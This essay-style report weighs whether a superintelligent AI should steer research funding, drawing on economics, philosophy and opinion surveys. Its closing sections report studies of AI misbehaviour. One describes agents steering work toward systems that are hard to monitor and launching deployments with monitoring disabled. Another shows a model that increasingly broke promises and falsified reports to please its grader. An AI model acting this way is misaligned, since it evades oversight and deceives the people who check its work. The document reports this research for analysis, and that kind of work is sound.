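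Lu and colleagues found that each big breakthrough in AI brought a burst of new ideas and then a decline, and each decline was steeper than the one before. They argue that a successful approach uses up the variety that its successor would have come from. They measured ideas by counting nouns in summaries, which is crude, and too few years have passed since ChatGPT to show whether the pattern will continue. But the history of AI supports their argument, because today's systems grew out of neural networks, which most of the field had given up on for decades. If a planner in 1995 had moved all the money to the leading approach, that might have ended the research that made modern AI possible.

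### Whether stronger AI would be more adventurous

Economists have tried to work out how AI's effect on the variety of research will change as AI improves. In two 2025 papers, Joshua Gans treats AI as a tool that fills gaps between things people already know. For example, if chemists have tested a battery with 10% and 20% of some additive, an AI might reliably predict how it will perform with 15%.

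*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises Gans's models, in which research becomes more cautious as AI begins to improve and more adventurous only after AI passes a certain level of ability. A weak AI can fill only small gaps in knowledge, which makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it. Once AI can fill large gaps, it becomes worthwhile for scientists to test something far from what anyone knows and let the AI work out what lies between.

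If Gans is right, today's evidence that AI narrows research is a poor guide to the effects of superintelligence, which may even broaden it. But in the models, very capable AI can also lead scientists to spread out too far. This leaves knowledge sparse and can slow economic growth, even though each scientist is more productive.

Bazzichi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model of competing companies. A company can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which is easy and brings a small improvement, or from distant fields, which is riskier but brings a large one. AI helps with both, especially distant combinations, but it also helps rivals overtake each invention sooner, which leaves the inventor less time to profit from it. In the model, a little AI leads companies to take bigger risks, but under some conditions a lot of AI sends them back to small improvements, because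 the threat of being overtaken outweighs the help with distant combinations.

The main difference between the two models is that Gans's scientist chooses where a discovery will be most useful, while the company in the other model is afraid of losing its market. This suggests that the effect of strong AI on variety will depend as much on how people pay for research as on the AI. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that when each invention adds fairly little to knowledge, companies choose combinations that are too close together, and a planner could make society better off by choosing more distant ones. A publicly funded AI would have no monopoly to lose, so it could act as that planner.

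The kind of competition researchers face also matters. In the gem game, competition pushed players to explore, because they earned nothing if too many of them were on the same mountain. In the company model, competition discourages exploration because it cuts the reward for success. A funder who wants variety should therefore discourage copying while keeping success profitable.

### Searching for novelty

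In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published a test of novelty search, an extreme form of exploration. The algorithm ignores the goal and rewards only behaviour that differs from anything seen before.

The researchers used simulated robots in a maze. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random control programs, keeps those that bring the robot closest to the exit, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. But a maze can contain a dead end right beside the exit. Robots that enter it score well, so the algorithm keeps producing robots that get stuck there. The real route may first lead away from the exit, and the algorithm discards every robot that takes it.

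Novelty search changes only the score. It records where each robot ends up, finds the nearest end points of other robots, past and present, and averages the distances to them:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k nearest end points. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. A robot with distances of 8, 9 and 13 scores 10, and the algorithm keeps it even if it finished further from the exit. It stores the most novel end points in an archive, so that later robots earn little for going to the same places. Once robots have filled the dead end, the only way to score well is to go somewhere else.

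In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 attempts. The algorithm that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3, about the same as choosing robots at random. In the easier maze both methods worked, but novelty search was about three times faster.

Research funders know the danger of backing a dead end. Airships improved steadily for decades, and a funder who measured progress by passengers carried might have kept paying to improve them. The steps that lead to an important technology often don't look like progress towards it. Early work on electricity didn't look like a way to improve communication, so nobody trying to build a faster messenger service would have paid for it.

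But when Lehman and Stanley opened up the outside of the maze, novelty search rarely found the exit, because robots could always do something new by wandering further into empty space. Research has even more room to wander, since there is no limit to the number of substances nobody has put in a battery, and nearly all of them are useless. A simulated robot also costs almost nothing, while a fund that spent its whole budget on unusual projects would run out of money.

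Later algorithms combine novelty with quality. They divide the possibilities into many categories and keep the best solution found in each, even if other categories have better ones. A fund could do this by supporting the strongest project in each of twenty approaches to storing energy, instead of the twenty strongest projects overall, which might all use lithium. Someone would still have to draw up the categories, and an approach that fits none of them would get no funding.

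### Bernal, Polanyi and Hayek

Long before AI, people argued about whether to direct research centrally. The British physicist J. D. Bernal made the case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought that British science was short of money, badly organised and wasteful, and that too much of it served private profit and preparation for war. In his view, scientists who asked to be left alone overlooked how companies and armies already directed them by choosing what to fund. Bernal, who admired the Soviet Union, wanted society to plan research around human needs such as food and health, with enough flexibility to follow up unexpected discoveries.

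Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was one of his main opponents. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagined a group assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. Giving each person a share of the pieces to work on alone would achieve little, because few of the pieces in any one share would fit together. The group would do better working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone adds a piece, the others can look for the next one that fits. Scientists do the same when they use each other's results to decide what to do next. Polanyi argued that if one person directed the whole group, nobody else's initiative would count, and the group would be no more effective than its director.

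Polanyi's objection that a directed group is only as effective as its director is powerful when the director is human. It is weaker if the director is a superintelligence, because the group might then be much more effective than people watching one another. To hold in that case, his argument needs the further claim that no director could see all the pieces.

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about economies, but its argument also applies to research. Much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments and is scattered in small pieces across society. Hayek's example was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. No central office could collect all such facts before they went out of date, but prices let people respond to them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the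 world use less of it without needing to know why.

Supporters of planning have long replied that better machines would solve the problem. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. A superintelligence that could read every laboratory's instruments would make this argument much stronger. It might learn that a machine gives unreliable readings on humid days, something a technician knows but has never written down. But people would still have reasons to hide some of what they know, especially from an AI that decides their funding.

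Hayek's argument is harder to answer. In a 1968 lecture, he described competition as a way of discovering things that nobody would otherwise know. Until somebody sells a cheap desktop DNA machine, there may be no facts for the AI to collect about what thousands of laboratories will do with it. An AI could forecast how they will use it, but the forecast could be wrong, and the way to find out is for somebody to sell the machine.

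Polanyi's favourite example of how little experts can foresee came from January 1945, when he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about practical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one. Thousands of people in a secret, centrally directed project were already building the first atomic bomb, which exploded a few months later. Polanyi took their failure as proof that nobody can predict what basic science will be good for, but the story shows that he and Russell didn't know what others knew. That supports Hayek, though the story also shows that a planned project could put the science to use.

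Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny* makes a more recent version of the argument, using effects of electricity that it suggests nobody could have foreseen. Kerosene lamps stained walls with soot, so people painted them dark red or green until electric light made white walls practical. Electric motors meant factories no longer had to place machines close to a steam engine, which helped make the assembly line possible. The essay concludes that humanity "has no helmsman", and that governments should act as umpires between people with different ambitions, however intelligent AI becomes. The examples are good evidence of human short-sightedness, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be equally short-sighted, so the essay's point about conflicting ambitions is stronger.

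History gives some support both for and against central direction of research. Central direction worked very well in the wartime United States, where the government organised companies to mass-produce penicillin. Supply grew from enough for about ten patients in mid-1942 to more than two million doses by the Normandy landings two years later. Scientists already knew the drug worked, and the aim was clear. In the Soviet Union, central direction did great harm because the government decided which theory of biology was true. It outlawed genetics in 1948 in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories and stopped anyone from showing that they were wrong.

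An AI would back false theories like Lysenko's much less often than Stalin's officials did. But it would still back some, and if it controlled all research funding, nobody else could pay for the experiments that would expose them. This part of the case against central direction holds even if the AI is far cleverer than everyone else.

### Whether many AIs would be enough

One way to keep research varied is to have many AIs with different aims each allocate part of the funding. This would restore some of the competition that Polanyi and Hayek valued. How much it would help depends on how differently the AIs actually think.

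Suppose again that ten untried projects each have a 10% chance of paying 100. This time an AI has picked them using its own theory of the field, which has a 50% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each project has a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the projects now tend to fail together.

| Who picks the ten projects | Expected best result |
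|---|---|
| One AI | 45 |
| Two AIs with independent theories, five projects each | 56 |
| Five AIs with independent theories, two projects each | 63 |
| Ten AIs with independent theories, one project each | 65 |

A second independent opinion adds 11 points, while going from five to ten adds only about 2. So a country might not need hundreds of AIs to keep its research varied. But their theories have to be independent. Ten AIs that share a theory count as one, and the result goes back to 45.

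Current models don't look very independent of one another. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and the answers were similar in meaning. The researchers think part of the cause is the stage of training in which developers reward answers that people like, which pushes models towards the consensus. Tang and Yang found the same kind of overlap, with an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models, compared with 0.599 between human papers. Using several companies' models adds less variety than one might expect, because the companies train them on much the same text in much the same way.

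AIs with different aims would probably fund different projects, but they could still make the same mistakes. For example, an AI told to reduce deaths and one told to reduce energy costs might both rely on the same false theory about how batteries age. To get independent theories, funders would need AIs that had learned from different evidence, such as one laboratory's unpublished failures, or had been trained in different ways. People would also add variety, even if their judgment were worse on average, as long as they didn't all consult the same AI first.

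A single AI could also keep research varied if instructed to. It could divide funding among rival theories, including ones it thought unlikely, and this might work better than relying on ten nearly identical AIs. But the AI would be choosing its own critics. It couldn't fund alternatives it hadn't thought of, and if it was wrong about a theory, the same error might affect which alternatives it considered reasonable.

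### Paying for variety

A funder could reward varied projects instead of choosing them directly. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose markets in which AI agents and laboratories trade research ideas, much like the one Kratsios imagines. They worry that agents built on similar models would all follow the same paths, including dead ends, and that markets would neglect basic science and the diseases of poor countries.

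To keep research varied, they mainly propose a novelty premium, a larger reward for an idea that challenges the consensus if experiments later confirm it. They also suggest giving the market explicit diversity objectives, so some resources go to directions most participants don't favour. Governments could reserve computing power for basic research, and a small share of the fees from commercial discoveries could pay for it. Charities could promise a fixed payment for a treatment for a neglected disease.

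Another proposal, from Tomašev and colleagues, directly addresses the streetlight effect with a paid registry of failed experiments, which would reward laboratories for telling others what did not work.

In the example of the ten teams, the known project pays 15 and an unknown one pays 10 on average. To make them equal, a funder would have to add an average of 5 per unknown project. It could pay a premium of 50 for each success, since one project in ten succeeds, or about 5.6 for each failure, since nine in ten fail. A large company can wait years for a premium, but a small laboratory may not survive long enough to collect one, so payment for failures would help it more.

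Paying for failures also gives people a reason to fail on purpose. An AI agent could run thousands of cheap, pointless experiments and collect a fee for each. Tomašev and colleagues would require laboratories to pay a deposit, which they would lose if an audit found their results false or worthless. They admit that this favours rich institutions, which can more easily afford to lock up the money.

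Neither payment stops ten teams from choosing the same unknown project, so a funder would also need to pay less for duplicates. This requires measuring how different two projects are, and an AI could learn to exploit any such measure because it is only a proxy. The measure Qian and colleagues used barely changed when a language model reworded the text, which is encouraging, but the rewording wasn't meant to make ordinary research look original. An agent paid extra for novelty would try to do that, so a fund would need experts to read some of the most unusual proposals and check that the research was as new as claimed.

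## Whether people may give this choice away

An AI's good record at choosing projects doesn't obviously settle whether a fund's board has the right to hand over the decision, or whether people who dislike the results would have to accept them. The board could still ask both questions even if the AI passed every test the fund could set, picked better projects than any panel, thought of technologies nobody had applied to develop, and kept research varied.

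### Why accuracy might not be enough

Heidari and Mohseni similarly assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument will still hold when the models improve. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. If it supplied a vaccine, people would use it, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

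They give three reasons for wanting more than the oracle's answers. Understanding is an achievement valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge it brings. It also lets people notice and correct mistakes, including those of the systems they rely on. Finally, a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

The value of understanding for its own sake gives people little reason to do the steering, since an astronomer can understand a galaxy just as well if an AI chose where to point the telescope. The need to correct mistakes is a stronger reason, because a check on the AI is of little use if it relies entirely on the AI. But this mainly supports keeping people able to inspect and stop the system, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would be a weaker reason if developers had solved alignment and could prove it.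 Self-government is the reason that would still apply if the AI were perfectly accurate and aligned, so most of the case for keeping the choice depends on it.

### The election analogy

Heidari and Mohseni defend self-government with their comparison to an election, which no forecast could replace.

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a candidate will win 54% of the vote, and officials cancel the election and install her. The same person governs, but she owes her position to the officials who trusted the forecast, and voters have no way to remove her next time. The forecast also depends on people listening to arguments during the campaign and making up their minds, which they do partly because they expect to vote. If everyone knew there would be no vote, there might soon be no settled opinion to predict. Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point about research: people form their values partly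 by deliberating, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered.

The analogy works well for choosing a government, but less well for choosing grants. Voters don't elect the panel that decides between two vaccine projects, and one of the vaccines works better regardless of what voters prefer, whereas an election has no correct answer apart from the one they give. The AI in the analogy reproduces the public's choice exactly, while supporters of AI steering want an AI that would sometimes choose differently because it knew better. Overriding people's choices needs more justification than predicting them, but it can also benefit them, for example by saving more lives.

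The analogy is therefore a much stronger reason to protect broad choices, such as how much danger to accept for a rise in income, than to protect the choice of individual projects. Heidari and Mohseni largely agree and point out that legislatures reserve full deliberation for important decisions.

### Kitcher's ideal discussion

Heidari and Mohseni take their view of deliberation from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) describes what he calls well-ordered science. Kitcher imagined representatives of different groups who begin with their own preferences, learn from experts what research could achieve, and hear what the others need. They then revise their preferences and try to agree on a research agenda. A representative who wanted money for battery research might learn how many people elsewhere die of a preventable disease and decide to give up part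 of that money. Kitcher preferred this process to a simple public vote because voters might neglect research whose value they didn't understand.

But Kitcher asked only that research, however people organise it, match the results that these discussions would have produced. An AI that could work out those results would seem to meet his standard even if nobody held the discussions. Heidari and Mohseni need the stronger claim that people must do the deliberating themselves.

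One argument for the stronger claim is that nobody can check what an ideal discussion would have concluded. The same problem applies to Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what humanity would want if it knew more. After a real discussion, the participants can object if somebody misreports what they decided.

### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund, one of the best-known critics of the expert's claim to power, also gives the strongest version of it. If some people know what a society ought to do, he writes, there is a strong reason to give them the power to see that it happens. But the reason is not conclusive. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but denies that this gives those people authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you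 boss?" He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund thinks a claim to rule over others must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, though it need not be acceptable to people who are crazy or vicious. Religion shows why someone might want this requirement. Even if one religion is true and its leaders know how everyone should live, that wouldn't entitle them to govern people who reasonably doubt it.

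In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applied the rule to the economist Bryan Caplan's suggestion of giving economists or graduates more political power. Estlund argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups would decide better, and that this was enough to defeat the suggestion, whether or not he shared their doubts.

Citizens could reasonably have many doubts about a steering AI, since a company trained it and its aims are hard to inspect. A long public record of accurate forecasts could remove some of these doubts. Few people think it reasonable to reject a weather service's forecasts after decades of accuracy. But such a record could not show that the AI gives safety the right weight against income. Estlund's objection is therefore fairly weak against an AI that estimates what a new battery will cost, and much stronger against one that decides how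 much risk the public should bear.

The legal philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argued that legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand. Algorithms threaten this even when they decide well, because people may not be able to follow their reasoning. Governments could keep algorithms out of some decisions, but they would lose the benefits. They could instead try to keep people involved, for example by having them review the results, but reviewers will struggle as the systems grow more complex. Danaher doubted that either response would succeed without giving up other things people value.

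A superintelligence might explain itself far better than the algorithms of 2016 could, and board members could question it for as long as they liked. That would only partly answer Danaher's worry, because a simple and convincing explanation might leave out the considerations that actually decided the matter, and the board might be unable to tell.

Citizens also need some way to recognise the right expert. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that obeying an expert helps people only if working out what the expert requires is easier than judging the issue themselves. It adds that in a society with many different outlooks, people may have good reason to trust different experts, in which case no expert has authority over everyone. Similarly, a farmer and a virologist might have sound reasons to trust different AI systems, which might recommend different budgets.

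### Judging by results

The opposing view is that political institutions are tools, that people should use whichever one produces the best results, and that a better decision-maker therefore has a better claim to decide. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan wrote that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He pointed out that a majority also bosses people about. Estlund accepted this in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and said that some bosses are legitimate, but insisted that knowing best is not enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

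Caplan suspected that Estlund's rule came close to a circular defence of democracy. The outcome depends largely on which points of view count as reasonable. The rule favours democracy by definition if it is reasonable to reject any unelected authority, but it could favour an AI with an excellent record if rejecting that AI is unreasonable.

The philosopher Jason Brennan answers Estlund differently. According to Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan thinks the fallacy is assuming that expertise is sufficient for power. His own claim, which is easier to defend, is that incompetence is a reason to withhold power. A defendant shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, and by the same reasoning a patient might object to a research board that chose badly.

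Brennan's argument is a good one against an incompetent board, but a board can be worse than a superintelligence and still be competent. A jury of careful people is legitimate even if a brilliant detective would reach the right verdict more often. The argument would justify removing a board only if its decisions fell below some acceptable minimum, though that minimum might rise once people had seen what an AI could do.

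The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that Estlund's objection does not defeat every argument for rule by those who know more. But he offers a separate reason to hesitate, which is that the options available may depend on who is choosing. A less expert group with better options could therefore do better than experts with worse ones.

The earlier vaccine example shows how that could happen. The board's choices saved 6,800 lives on average and the AI's saved 8,400. If people distrusted the AI's choice and 20% fewer of them took the vaccine, the AI's average would fall to about 6,720, slightly below the board's. Someone who judges by results can accept this argument, since it is about results, but it gives people a reason to keep the decision only while they distrust the AI.

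### The price of keeping the choice

If people do trust the AI, keeping the decision means losing 1,600 more lives in that example, and the loss across all of medicine could be very large.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that people can use a treatment before they understand it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. In an emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would even let AI do the research and interpret the results alone, provided that the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves the exception, and researchers disclose it and prioritise understanding the results afterwards. They admit that money spent on explaining what already works can't go towards finding something new.

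These replies are mostly about understanding, and human direction has a different drawback. It need not cause much delay, because people can debate next year's priorities while this year's research continues. The greater harm comes from choosing worse projects, and Heidari and Mohseni don't say how many lives lost this way would be too many. Many people would probably let an AI overrule the public to save a million people but not to save ten, which implies that they value self-government but think enough lives can outweigh it.

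It is also hard to claim that an AI would take control of research away from the public, because the public has so little now. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge this, and reply that societies should make deliberation more inclusive. That is a good aim, but an AI available now would be an alternative to today's panels rather than to the more inclusive deliberation they hope for.

Businesses account for most R&D spending, and voters don't choose their projects. A company that let an AI allocate its research budget would take no decision away from voters, although the products could still affect everyone. Voters do have a weak influence over publicly funded research. Unelected panels choose the projects, but the agencies that appoint them answer to ministers and legislators, whom voters can replace. Voters would lose that influence if an AI that nobody could remove made the choices instead.

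### What people say they want

In surveys, most people oppose letting AI govern, although the result varies with the question. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and asked half of them its question about governing. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40. The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that studies public participation in decisions about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries.

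| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | How much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country" | 4% big, 23% small, 60% none, 13% not sure |
| American adults | Whether AI will ever reach a point where they "would trust it to make important decisions" for them | 13% yes, 54% no, 33% not sure |
| Likely American voters aged 18 to 39 | Whether to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI "control the majority of public policy decisions" | 41% support, 49% oppose, 10% not sure |
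| People in 69 countries | Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agree |
| People in 69 countries | Whether AI should decide the rules everyone lives under, if it decides more accurately than people | 65.8% never |

There are reasons to be careful with the 41% figure. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that called the findings an "incredibly dangerous trajectory", sponsored the poll. The question, which The Washington Times (2025) printed in full, began "If AI continues to improve", and respondents could only support the proposal, oppose it or say they weren't sure. When the Collective Intelligence Project offered people several ways to handle community decisions, 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, 8.4% chose a person who does so, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. The two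 polls surveyed different groups of people, but much of the apparent support for AI rule may reflect frustration with politicians rather than a wish to stop deciding.

People felt this frustration well before chatbots became popular. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions.

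The answers from the 69 countries are the most relevant to Estlund's argument, because the question about rules asked people to assume that AI was more accurate. About two-thirds still answered "never". Many also agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and 67% were under 35, so the exact percentages may not hold for the wider public. Still, the answers suggest that better models alone won't persuade people.

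People are also wary of AI in smaller decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. People may be more willing to delegate research. In Pew's survey, 31% wanted AI to play a big role in developing new medicines, and only 18% wanted it to play none. But none of these questions covered whether AI should decide which disease to work on, which is a separate matter from developing a medicine.

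### Voting to delegate

If a majority voted, after a long and fair debate, to let an AI divide the research budget, the decision would seem to have the authority that Heidari and Mohseni ask for. They allow a democratic process to set human understanding aside in an emergency, but say that human direction must stay in force even then. This limit is hard to explain if authority comes from deliberation, because the public would have deliberated about giving up direction too.

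One explanation is that people can't use their freedom to abolish it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. A people that permanently handed over its decisions would do something similar. Mill's argument is much weaker against handing over one budget, since the voters would still control everything else, and weaker still if they could take the budget back.

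Permanent delegation would also bind people who had no vote. If an electorate were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80, and 60% of every age group voted to delegate, then after 20 years about a third of the electorate would be people who had been too young to vote. Those who had voted yes would fall below half of the electorate after about ten years, and to 41% after 20.

Thomas Jefferson made a calculation of this kind in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He worked out from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that this would cause constant upheaval, and that people who leave a law in place can reasonably count as accepting it. Madison's reply is convincing for ordinary laws, because later voters can repeal them, but not for a delegation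 that they have no power to end.

Some constitutions bind later voters. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which removes one option to protect voters' power over the others. A permanent grant of authority to an AI would instead remove their power over a whole area of policy. In Britain, such a grant would be legally impossible, because no Parliament can stop a later one from repealing its acts. But a grant might still become permanent in practice if people depended on the AI too much to switch it off.

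### Whether a power to revoke is enough

Democracies already delegate important decisions on terms they can change. The British government let the Bank of England set interest rates in 1997, and few people think that British voters stopped governing themselves as a result. Parliament confirmed the arrangement in law in 1998. Ministers still set the inflation target, and Parliament could take back the power to set interest rates by repealing the law.

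Delegating to AI on the same terms would answer much of the argument from self-government. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* suggests that people may accept AI agents if human judgement, transparency and a means of redress remain. But a legal power to revoke the delegation is useful only if people can tell when to use it. Voters might notice a failed vaccine but wouldn't notice that the AI had never funded a better one. If the AI also wrote the reports on its performance, they might never see a reason to revoke its authority.

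People would also need to be able to manage without the AI. Heidari and Mohseni want a scientific community to keep its skills so that it doesn't depend entirely on one system. If people hadn't assessed research programmes for twenty years, voters who dismissed the AI would have no competent panel to replace it, and might keep an AI they disliked because the alternative was worse.

Revoking the AI's authority also doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose it approved cheap desktop DNA machines without reliable screening. Voters could remove it at the next election, but by then thousands of laboratories might own the machines. Revocation can stop a bad battery programme from wasting more money, but it is poor protection against a technology that spreads before anyone sees the danger. People would need to approve decisions about such technologies beforehand.

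Whoever holds the power may also resist losing it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and for centuries they stepped down. The limit failed in the first century BC, when generals commanded armies loyal to them, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An AI that only recommended grants would have no such means of resistance, but one that also ran laboratories, paid researchers and advised the legislature might, especially if it was badly aligned.

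An expiry date would help counter people's tendency to leave existing arrangements alone. If the AI's authority lasts until voters end it, it continues whenever they are busy or divided. Having it lapse every three years unless the legislature renews it would require somebody to make the case for it again. The expiry date would do little, though, if the legislature renewed the authority without examining it.

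### Taking the choice out of politics

All of this assumes that the public gets to decide whether to delegate. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence already takes such choices away. He writes that executives describe its arrival as inevitable, as if technology were a force of nature rather than the result of decisions about money and infrastructure. Because investors and researchers act on this prediction, superintelligence attracts resources, other kinds of AI go short of funds, and the prediction begins to come true. The supposed danger then becomes a reason to leave everything to the companies, since slowing down for a public debate would look irresponsible.

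O'Sullivan thinks citizens can judge these matters. They debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines, and could decide whether the police should use AI to predict crime without understanding how developers train it. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over contested local uses of AI and put key computing resources under public or cooperative ownership.

O'Sullivan's essay treats superintelligence as speculation whose predicted date keeps moving back, a view that the mathematical results of 2026 make much harder to maintain. But the essay's political argument doesn't depend on the forecast. Even if superintelligence is close, people still have to decide what to build and whom it should serve. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in Prospect that developers could aim for tools that extend what people can do, as the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed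 in 1960, instead of machines that replace them. People who ask only whether a superintelligence should steer research may assume that the earlier decision to build one is already settled.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 78.4% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in May 2026 felt they had little or no say in how companies and governments develop and regulate AI. If they are right, a public vote on whether to hand research to an AI would give them more influence than they have now, even if they voted to hand it over.

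### A British call for permanent human control

Warnings about superintelligence can also lead politicians to claim more authority, the opposite of what O'Sullivan describes. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and said elected governments must shape AI's future (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

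Burnham wants the agreement to ensure that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. He also wants developers to report risks and incidents, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and safeguards to keep AI out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors. Other countries may not accept these proposals.

The principle would rule out giving an AI authority that nobody could take back. It would not clearly rule out letting an AI divide a research budget if people could overrule its decisions. That would depend largely on whether "control" means choosing the direction of research or only being able to stop the AI. At AI companies that monitor their agents, staff can overrule any agent but see almost nothing of what the agents do, so being able to stop an AI can give people very little control.

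"Always" would also forbid later voters from giving an AI permanent authority, even if they wanted to. But those voters could leave an international agreement if they came to think it was a mistake, whereas people who had permanently handed over the choice could not take it back.

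## Whose interests a steering AI would serve

A legislature that let an AI divide the research budget would expect it to serve the public. The AI might instead serve aims it had picked up in training, the company that owned it, or applicants who had learned to trick it. People might not notice until they could no longer, in practice, take back control of the budget. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix these problems, and a bias would do more damage in an AI that was good at getting results.

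### The AI's own aims

An AI's "aims" are whatever outcomes its choices consistently favour, whether or not anyone intended them. People still choose the main directions of research at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues worry about what would happen if companies gave that job to a badly aligned agent. The agent could steer the company towards the kinds of AI that are hardest for people to monitor. It could also approve safety experiments that waste resources, or use computing power to improve its own hacking skills. Each generation could then pass its bad alignment on to a more capable successor, a process the researchers call a "misalignment cycle".

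A bias like this is harder to spot in a research agenda than in a computer program, because a sabotaged program may fail a test. Suppose an AI recommends a new design because it runs 10% faster, even though people can't follow its reasoning the way they could follow the old design's. A sensible engineer might recommend it too, so one such choice wouldn't prove bias. Only a long series of choices that all reduced oversight would look suspicious.

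Pistillo and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something that has happened. But they report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A fund therefore couldn't rely on such tests to show that its AI was safe to put in charge.

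### Pleasing the grader

An AI can also go wrong by learning to please whoever scores its work. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. During the run, an automated grader scored the model's answers, and training reinforced whatever scored well. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Nobody can tell which one the model is doing while the grader rewards what the developers intend.

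To separate what a grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders want, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made a model expect the two to conflict. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained copies of the model on them. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

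| How often the model broke its promise | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, regardless of which option the grader preferred. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested trivial coding style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers grew during training, while its preference between users and developers changed much less.

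A fund that trained its AI on experts' ratings could run into the same problem, and it would not find out for years whether the projects were good. An AI that aimed to please would also do well on honesty tests, because those tests reward honesty.

However, the study has little direct bearing on choosing research. It used mostly short, simple coding tasks and a single training run, and the versions it tested had received no safety training. It also doesn't show that a model would seek power or favour successors that are hard to monitor. A model that seeks approval may even be fairly manageable while competent people are checking its work. Højmark and colleagues expect it to fail where nobody is checking, or where the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good. The second problem is common in long-term research funding.

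One warning sign would be an AI that recommends different projects when it expects different people to judge them. A fund could test for this by telling the AI that a new panel will score its choices. The result might mislead, though, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a setup as a test. Pistillo and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power AI agents can use without permission, and recording every time an agent makes a decision reserved for people.

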